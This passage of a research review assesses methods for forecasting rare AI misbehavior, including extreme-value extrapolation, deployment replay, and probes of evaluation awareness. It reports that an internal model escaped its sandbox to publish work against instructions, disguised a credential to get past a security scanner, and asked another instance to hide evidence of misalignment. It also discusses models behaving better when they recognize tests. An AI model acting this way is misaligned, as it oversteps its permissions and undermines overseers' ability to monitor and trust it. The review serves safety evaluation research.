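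The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the questions and was also the model under test. There were 41 questions on power-seeking, 33 on self-preservation and 33 on self-exfiltration. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, one question asked whether the model would resist or accept a temporary shutdown required for an update. The input ended just before the letter of the answer, so the elicitation probability was the probability the model gave to the misaligned option's letter.

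For each question, Jones and colleagues took 100 to 1,000 system prompts as the test and predicted the highest probability of the misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They then compared the prediction with the actual highest probability. They repeated this for as many separate splits of the 100,000 prompts as possible, but deployments of 50,000 or more allowed only one split per question.

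Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and calculates the expected maximum from its average and standard deviation. It therefore relies mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in the probability and, converted from the average logarithmic error, the factor by which a forecast was typically off:

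| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, all single questions | 0.05 (factor of 1.1) | 0.12 (factor of 1.3) |
| Worst query, no test query above 0.5 | 0.14 (factor of 1.5) | 0.18 (factor of 1.9) |
| Worst query, groups of ten questions | 0.07 (factor of 1.3) | 0.06 (factor of 1.4) |
| Share of system prompts above 0.5 | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

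In their plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the error is about 2.5 times lower than the baseline's. But that row includes questions on which some system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. If the highest test value is 0.9, the highest deployment value is very probably between 0.9 and 1, so almost any method will come close. The second row covers questions on which no test value has yet exceeded 0.5, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. The error there is nearly three times as large as in the first row, and only about 1.3 times lower than the baseline's.

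The methods tie in the third row. For each system prompt, Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten random questions of the same type by taking their average, geometric average or minimum. The log-normal method had a slightly smaller error in the probability, and the Gumbel-tail method had a slightly smaller logarithmic error. The Gumbel-tail method's lack of a clear advantage here matters because a combined score probably comes closer to measuring a general tendency than one question does.

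The method's advantage is clearest in the last row, where Jones and colleagues forecast what share of system prompts would push the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, using only tests in which no prompt had done so. Errors by a factor of 11 are large, since with a forecast of 1 in 20,000 the true share could be about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000, but the baseline was useless. Making the test ten times larger barely reduced the Gumbel-tail error. Averaging the forecasts from many separate tests cut it to a factor of about 3.4, but a developer usually has only one test.

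The experiment did not forecast aggregate risk for misaligned actions, so it doesn't predict how likely a model that samples its answers would be to choose a misaligned action at least once.

### Why the forecasts run high

On single questions, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 24% of the time, while the log-normal method did so about 90% of the time. By the definition Jones and colleagues use, an exactly correct forecast would be too low about 63% of the time, rather than the 50% they give for an unbiased method. The forecast is the value that one query in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. The Gumbel-tail method's upward bias is therefore larger than a comparison with 50% suggests.

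Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to step 3 of the fit. The highest of 1,000 scores is assigned a share of 1 in 1,001, which is right on average for the share but too high on average for its logarithm. The line therefore rises too fast, and for a fit to ten points, the expected error from this source is upward at every deployment size. Other ways of assigning the shares remove this bias, but not the random error.

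Schwarzer and Niekum argue that nobody can rely on the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points, the size of the deployment and the shape of the tail.

### Dangerous chemicals and pathogens

The larger set of experiments concerned misuse. For each of ten chemical and nine biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries designed to draw out dangerous information. They tested these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the model's probability of writing one fixed harmful sentence or keyword.

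Errors were much larger here because the probabilities were tiny. The worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for the log-normal method, and 72% were within a factor of ten. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. However, the average error for forecasts from 1,000 queries to 90,000 was a factor of 16. If these results are comparable, the 14% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least about 300 on average, even if all the others were off by a full factor of ten. Forecasts of behavior frequency were off by a factor of about 6. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20.

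In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped the fixed sentence. They sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those with a relevant keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for simply reusing the highest value from the test. When the worst-query risk was below 0.5 in the test and above it in the deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This is encouraging because the experiment was the closest of their tests to real use. But the 75% figure doesn't account for false alarms, and a method that tends to overestimate risk may raise many of them.

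Sampling so many responses takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to get the probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later developed the idea. Their estimates also no longer rely on hand-picked sentences.

The forecasts also helped in choosing between two models for writing attack queries, one that could write many and one that wrote fewer but better ones. The forecasts were right about which model was the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

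### What ten points can support

Fitting only ten points keeps ordinary queries from distorting the line, but it makes the slope uncertain. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten random points has a standard error of about a third of its value at best. In the worked example, a slope one third lower or higher changes the forecast from 0.13 to 0.05 or 0.26 for 100,000 queries, and from 0.67 to 0.35 or 0.85 for a billion. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set. They give no uncertainty intervals but recommend adding them, and they suggest checking for each forecast whether the chosen extreme-value distribution fits. Using more points would make the slope more certain, but would include queries from a part of the distribution where the line may not be straight. The beta-binomial model of Kazdan and colleagues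 assumes a shape for the whole distribution, not just the tail.

Another limit is how far the study extrapolated. No deployment in it was more than 1,000 times the size of the test, and all were small enough to test directly. Jones and colleagues reply that measuring the ground truth for billions of queries would cost too much, and that a billion is only slightly farther away on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and the experiments checked at most three. A slight bend in the tail that hardly affects the forecast over three steps could make it badly wrong over six.

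Their results on misaligned actions also come from one model, which wrote its own questions and system prompts. As with other forced-choice tests, the model's choices may not predict its actions. In both questions that the paper prints in full, the misaligned answer is option A, so a preference for that letter would have raised the measured probabilities. A stable letter bias might not make the forecasts much less accurate, since it would affect test and deployment alike, but the forecasts would then partly reflect a preference for the letter A rather than for misaligned actions.

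### A later test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts, taken from conversations labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They defined the risk as the probability that a response begins with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, the forecast for the riskiest deployment prompt was too low.

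In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, a forecast from 250 test prompts to a deployment of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum chose this example to show a large error, but the deployment was only eight times the size of the test, and they had fitted the line to 50 points instead of ten. The error is strong evidence against treating the method as generally reliable or generally cautious. It doesn't overturn the results on misaligned actions, because an offensive first word is a very different behavior, and Schwarzer and Niekum did not test power-seeking or self-preservation.

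The forecast error has three parts. The first is the noise from fitting a few random points, which tends to push forecasts up. The second is the bend in the tail. The forecast is too high if the tail is thinner than a straight-line fit predicts, as with the bell curve in the worked example, and too low if the tail is thicker. The third arises when the test lacks a rare kind of query that appears in the deployment, and it always pushes the forecast down.

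A demonstration of the third part used a small model whose system prompt told it to keep a password secret. Most user prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, and about 0.3% were attack strings that a computer search had optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attack strings, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line drawn from such a test described the ordinary attempts correctly but gave no information about the attack strings. A better way of drawing the line would not help, because no forecaster that sees only common queries can predict a model's scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about them.

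This problem arises even when test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume a shared source and study only the change in the number of queries. They hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build tests from earlier usage or a small beta release, but they concede that attackers adapt and that people use models in new ways. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test only from the mildest family of password prompts and the deployment from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost indistinguishable by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

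Jones and colleagues partly address this problem by suggesting that developers keep forecasting after release. A developer can track the highest elicitation probability so far and refit the line as real queries arrive. A new kind of query would then enter the data soon after users began sending it. But the first such query could still lead to harm, so for a sufficiently dangerous behavior the updated forecast would come too late.

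### Changing the model to suit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast, instead of improving the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large deployment, measure the forecast error, and train the model to reduce it. In the password task, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely.

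A model can become easier to forecast by becoming worse. In an early run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking changes that would raise a query's risk score or, in a gentler version, penalizing increases above the original score. On the toxic prompts, the gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets.

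Training a model on a measurement can also make that measurement unreliable. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked about 8,000 longer replies from a trained model with four billion parameters and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original model. A similar check would be much harder for power-seeking because there is no single string to search for.

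### One model at a time

Jones and colleagues call their curve a scaling law, a term that usually refers to larger models or more training. But their curve plots the number of queries to one model, so it does not forecast the next model, whose tail may differ in slope, height or curvature.

The password experiments show that a little training can change the tail a lot. In the gentler version of the training, 200 steps changed the model's ordinary next-token probabilities very little but reduced the highest leak probability by a factor of about 400 on average. The line fitted before those steps would have been badly wrong after them. Developers usually change a model far more than that between releases, and those changes could make rare bad behavior more likely instead of less.

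To forecast a future model's behavior, a developer would have to fit a line to each of several earlier models and find a pattern in how a and b change from one model to the next, which neither paper attempts.

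## Forecasts checked against deployed models

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation forecasts a new model's behavior before release by running it on conversations that users had with its predecessor, rather than by extrapolating from earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares these forecasts with rates measured after release. Jones and colleagues could check their extreme-value forecasts only against larger sets of test queries, not real use.

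### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehavior, and write instructions for a judge model for each kind worth tracking.
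4. Count the share of responses that the judge flags for each kind. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues express the error as a factor:

error = the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast

If the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the error is 1.5 when the actual rate turns out to be 15 or 6.7.

The forecast assumes that users will send the new model much the same mix of messages, but it doesn't depend on any trend across earlier models. Because the same judge labels both sets of responses, the comparison tests how well the method predicts the judge's flags, including mistaken ones.

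The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their reasoning versions. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, 11 of them disallowed content such as harassment and nine misaligned behavior such as lying about tool use. One of the nine is writing in the chain of thought that a test is under way, but none is resisting shutdown or gaining power.

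### Forecasts registered before the outcomes

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model and dated 5 March, already included some early estimates. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

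OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, calls these predictions pre-registered. The team finalized the forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but more than a month after the release. The revision didn't improve every forecast. For harassment, the revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 responses, which was further from the actual rate of 63.4 than the system card's estimate of 46.6.

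After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes that had favored the simulation. One had made a rival method look worse than it was, and the other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts.

### How close the forecasts came

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Error (factor) |
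|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Writing that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

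OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all forecasts and says the largest errors can be roughly ten times that. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so repeating the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues therefore compared the simulation directly with that simple alternative. Their registered score for each behavior was

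−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast, K the number of flagged responses and N the number of all responses. Lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average was slightly worse than that of the previous model's rates. The study's main registered hypothesis thus found no support (p = 0.66).

The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. Excluding fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead of the old rates, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. By the simpler error factor, the simulation was closer than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Old rates predict well when little has changed, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

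The other baseline was OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The team converted scores on these prompts into rates by fitting a line for each behavior to the three earlier models, which is a fairly weak baseline because each line rests on so few points. The simulation was closer for six of the nine behaviors that this set covers. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

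### Up or down

A developer may mainly want to know whether a behavior will become more common. For disallowed content, the study has 27 comparisons, nine at each of three releases. In the 13 where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten comparisons and the prompts in seven. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times.

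The figure of 12 out of 13 is also limited because nobody could have picked those 13 comparisons in advance. We can instead select comparisons by the size of the forecast change. Based on the rounded rates in the paper's appendix, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 comparisons, and the forecast direction was right in ten of them. A large forecast change is therefore useful evidence, at least for behaviors as common as these.

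### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages in this replay are the ones GPT-5.4 actually received, so any gap between the replay and real traffic comes from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and the version that serves users, which they say they have since fixed.

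This is encouraging, since software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask. But for a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation. A single rate for a model is therefore an average over a particular period.

### What sets the detection floor

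OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The paper doesn't state this limit, but it matches the roughly 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average. By the rule of three, a behavior must occur in about 1 in 67,000 messages to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a replay of that size.

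Discovering a new kind of misbehavior takes more cases. For their audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed they would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten such behaviors and a 5% chance of missing at least one. With 700,000 conversations, the detection threshold is about 1 in 35,000 conversations. Under the same rule, a replay of 200,000 has a threshold of about 1 in 10,000.

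The audit found no new behaviors in GPT-5.4. The only evidence that it would detect one is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A replay would have revealed calculator hacking before that release, but the behavior was fairly common and the team ran the check after the release.

As with any direct count, detecting rarer behaviors requires more messages. Williams and colleagues suggest instead replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would still miss dangers that arise only when users give the new model tasks its predecessor couldn't do.

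### A public substitute

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a collection that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

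*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replaying WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and the older models in them did not behave this way. Misbehavior therefore doesn't have to be present in the original conversation to appear in the replay. But for six behaviors that mostly concern agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat is of little use for studying these behaviors because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages.

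Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models they could compare, the resulting ranking was nearly identical to one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with artificial conversations about deception, self-preservation and other serious risks. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs dangerous behavior. Sheahan and Carroll also consider the possibility that common failures, such as poor refusals, largely determine the Petri scores too. In that case, a good overall score would be weak evidence that self-preservation is rare.

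### When a model recognizes the test

A common objection to all safety tests is that a model may behave better when it recognizes one. If w is the share of test runs in which it does,

measured rate = w × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 99% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. Its measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, and a larger test will make that figure more precise without correcting the error.

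*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming, and the share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warns that the models also became more aware of being tested, which may have affected these results, so the true improvement could be smaller. Such awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened with the newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulated security challenge.

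Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also used one monitor to search the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and another to search for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

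| Source of the conversations | Labeled as a test | Writes that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

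The copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The 26.80% comes mainly from one test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which made up roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never wrote that it was being tested, although a copy of the model labeled nearly every transcript as a test.

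Replay comes far closer to real traffic than the traditional tests do, but the match isn't exact. The model wrote about being tested in roughly 54 of 299,000 real conversations and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a gap too large to be chance. A reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to tool errors and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test even in real use.

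Similar percentages also don't prove that a model can't distinguish the two, because the copy was shown one transcript at a time and could have been reacting to different features in each group. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues another model's conversation and might detect the difference in style. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring, since the model wrote about being tested at a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 in the replay and 2.2 in real use. But if the replay used about 200,000 conversations, the first rate represents only about five cases.

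Replay thus largely answers the objection for common misbehavior in ordinary chats, but not for behaviors too rare for it to detect, which include most of the severe ones. To study those, testers still have to build scenarios that make them more likely, and GPT-5.2's copy recognized almost all such scenarios as tests.

### Agents and simulated tools

A single agent run can include hundreds of tool calls. Replaying a run with working tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Restoring every file, server and website to its earlier state is usually impossible.

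Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, giving the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. Without these aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

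This is an impressive result for typical runs, but rare misbehavior is likely to depart from what was recorded. Suppose a new model finds a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and contacts a server that the old model never used. The simulating model has no earlier reply to copy, so it has to make one up. If it reports that the connection failed, the new model may give up and the run will look harmless. If the reply is implausible, the new model may realize that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues concede that the original run is less helpful when the new model acts very differently. A future model might also notice flaws in the simulation that GPT-5.4 missed.

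OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast made this way before the model's release. The monitor rated severity from 0 to 4. For both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it rated 0.01% of final turns at severity 3 and none at severity 4. GPT-5.5 had slightly more low-severity cases, such as ignoring a user's limits on code changes or acting when the user had only asked a question.

The monitor's mistakes also matter here. It recognized 97.6% of known severity-3 cases. To test how it would handle new kinds of misbehavior, OpenAI removed the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases 3 or higher, although it rated 95% at least 2. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases rated 3 or 4.

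### Behaviors first noticed in use

Some out-of-scope actions were discovered only after people began using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by employees, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

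In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, but the contest rules called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted its work publicly. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from using an access credential. It split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

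OpenAI doesn't report whether earlier tests recorded a low rate of such actions. Their failure to capture these actions could mean that many relevant runs produced no cases or that the tests included no relevant runs. OpenAI says that earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission because they were less persistent and found no weakness, but it doesn't say how many times they tried.

Greater persistence alone could produce an apparently sudden rise in the escape rate. Suppose each attempt to escape a sandbox has an independent 0.1% chance of success. An earlier model that stops after five attempts would escape in 0.5% of runs, while a later model that makes 1,000 attempts would escape in 63%. The chance per attempt is the same for both, and a tester could have estimated it from the earlier model's attempts. The published cases are consistent with this explanation, but also with later models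 being better at finding weaknesses or more willing to use them.

The closest thing to an earlier measurement is in the GPT-5.5 system card. About three months before the July post, replay had found serious misbehavior by coding agents at a rate of 0.01%. But that figure covers other models and many kinds of misbehavior, so it can't be used as the starting point for a trend in sandbox escapes.

OpenAI later restored limited access with new training and a monitor that follows the whole run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only some low-severity ones. It also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the remaining rate.

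Reports on the next public model describe similar behavior. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model took or attempted actions users had not asked for, though at low absolute rates. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses incidents that OpenAI shared with it from internal use. In some of these, a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is closer to self-protection than the sandbox cases, although it doesn't involve avoiding shutdown.

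METR adds that much lower rates of misbehavior in future models could make it more worried, because the models may have learned to evade detection. In its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw considerable situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. A replay judged by the same monitor before and after release wouldn't reveal such evasion. If a model hid its misbehavior equally well before and after release, the forecast would match the measured rate and both would be too low. METR thinks that ruling out evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

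## Changes across model size and training

Researchers have compared different models, or one model at different points in its training, on evaluation awareness, situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and how well it uses that knowledge), and broad misbehavior that develops during fine-tuning. None of these comparisons measures how often agents resist shutdown.

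### Two studies of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, September 2025) reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size along a power law, which would let researchers forecast it in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, June 2026) found that evaluation awareness changed unevenly with size in one model family and declined in another.

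Both studies used probes, which look for a difference in a model's internal activity and ignore what the model writes. The method works as follows:

1. Run 203 pairs of short prompts through the model. In each pair, one version points to a test and the other to ordinary use.
2. At each layer, average the activity over each group and subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction is the probe.
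3. Run 400 new prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and score each one by how far its activity lies along that direction.
4. Calculate the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
5. Report the result for the best layer.

The 400 prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a large public test. Chaudhary and colleagues report results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but they name only ten. The models come from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families. They excluded Qwen 2.5 because its results looked anomalous and because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmark questions in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size.

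Manek tested 11 models, six of them from Qwen 2.5. He also asked each model directly whether each of the 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
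| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 50.8% (of usable answers) |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 51.5% (of usable answers) |

The largest differences are too big to be noise. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The drop between the Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three times the standard error of the difference, and the decline in Gemma 2 is more than four times its standard error. The gap between the two largest Qwen models could easily be due to chance.

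### Why the two studies disagree

Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and neither found a smooth rise in it, so the disagreement is partly about whether Qwen should count. Manek checked for contamination by giving the models the first 60% of each SAD question to complete, and by comparing how predictable SAD questions and similar ones were to the models. Neither check suggested that any of the models had memorized the questions, though a model could still have read a lot about AI testing in general. Without evidence of contamination on this test, Qwen should count as a counterexample to the proposed law.

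Manek also objects that the earlier study had only one or two sizes per family. This is true of three of its families, but the study included five sizes of Gemma 3. Gemma 3 might really behave differently from Gemma 2.

The two studies also scored the probes differently. Manek took the highest AUROC of any layer, while Chaudhary and colleagues took the largest distance from 0.5 in either direction. If one layer had an AUROC of 0.60 and another had 0.20, the second probe would separate the prompts well but in reverse. Manek's score would be 0.60, which is 0.10 above chance, while Chaudhary and colleagues' score would be 0.30. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found AUROCs below chance at several layers, so such reversals occur. Rescoring Gemma 2 by distance from 0.5 might shrink or remove its decline.

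The evidence for a power law is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues support it with a smoothed trend line and report no exponent or test of fit. Their score can't exceed 0.5, so no power law could continue indefinitely. They also tried three chat templates (the standard formatting around a user's message) on GPT-OSS-20B, and the default gave a much higher score than the other two, so templates are another source of variation between families.

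It is also unclear whether the probes measure recognition of a test. In the two largest Qwen models, the probe worked best on one of the first few layers, and the earlier study found the same for Qwen 32B and the largest Gemma 3. Manek suggests that larger models may encode a prompt's context more abstractly in early layers. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects particular words, since the first layers have done little processing of the text.

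Heidari and colleagues applied a similar probe to six newer models and compared its scores with what the models wrote. The probe distinguished tests from real chats in all six, with a best AUROC above 0.7. Yet a judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test, and the probe predicted which prompts would produce such signs hardly better than a random direction did. Pushing a model's activity toward the "evaluation" side of the probe's direction made it mention tests more often in most of the models they tried, so the direction has some effect on what models write.

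Manek's results are good evidence against a single scaling law for all model families, but they don't prove that larger models are worse at recognizing tests. The largest model he tested has 32 billion parameters, and a low AUROC means only that one simple method failed to separate the prompts. When he asked the models directly, he also counted only their most likely answer. The log-odds of "evaluation" against "deployment" would have shown changes too small to alter that answer.

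### Tests of situational awareness

Besides recognition of tests, SAD's 12,000 or so questions cover abilities such as recognizing the model's own text and predicting its own behavior. SAD-mini, which is cheaper to run, has 2,904 multiple-choice questions. In one example from Inspect Evals' *SAD*, a guide to running the test, the model is given a question about whether it would say a certain sentence. It must then choose whether the text of that question most likely came from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment.

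TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists SAD-mini scores for 23 models. The best scores rose from 61% for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 67% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, 75% for o1-preview in September 2024, and 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, scored only 56%, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-4. Scores also didn't rise steadily with size among the Llama 2 base models, which scored 47% with 7 billion parameters, 42% with 13 billion, and 50% with 70 billion. The list has no models from 2026.

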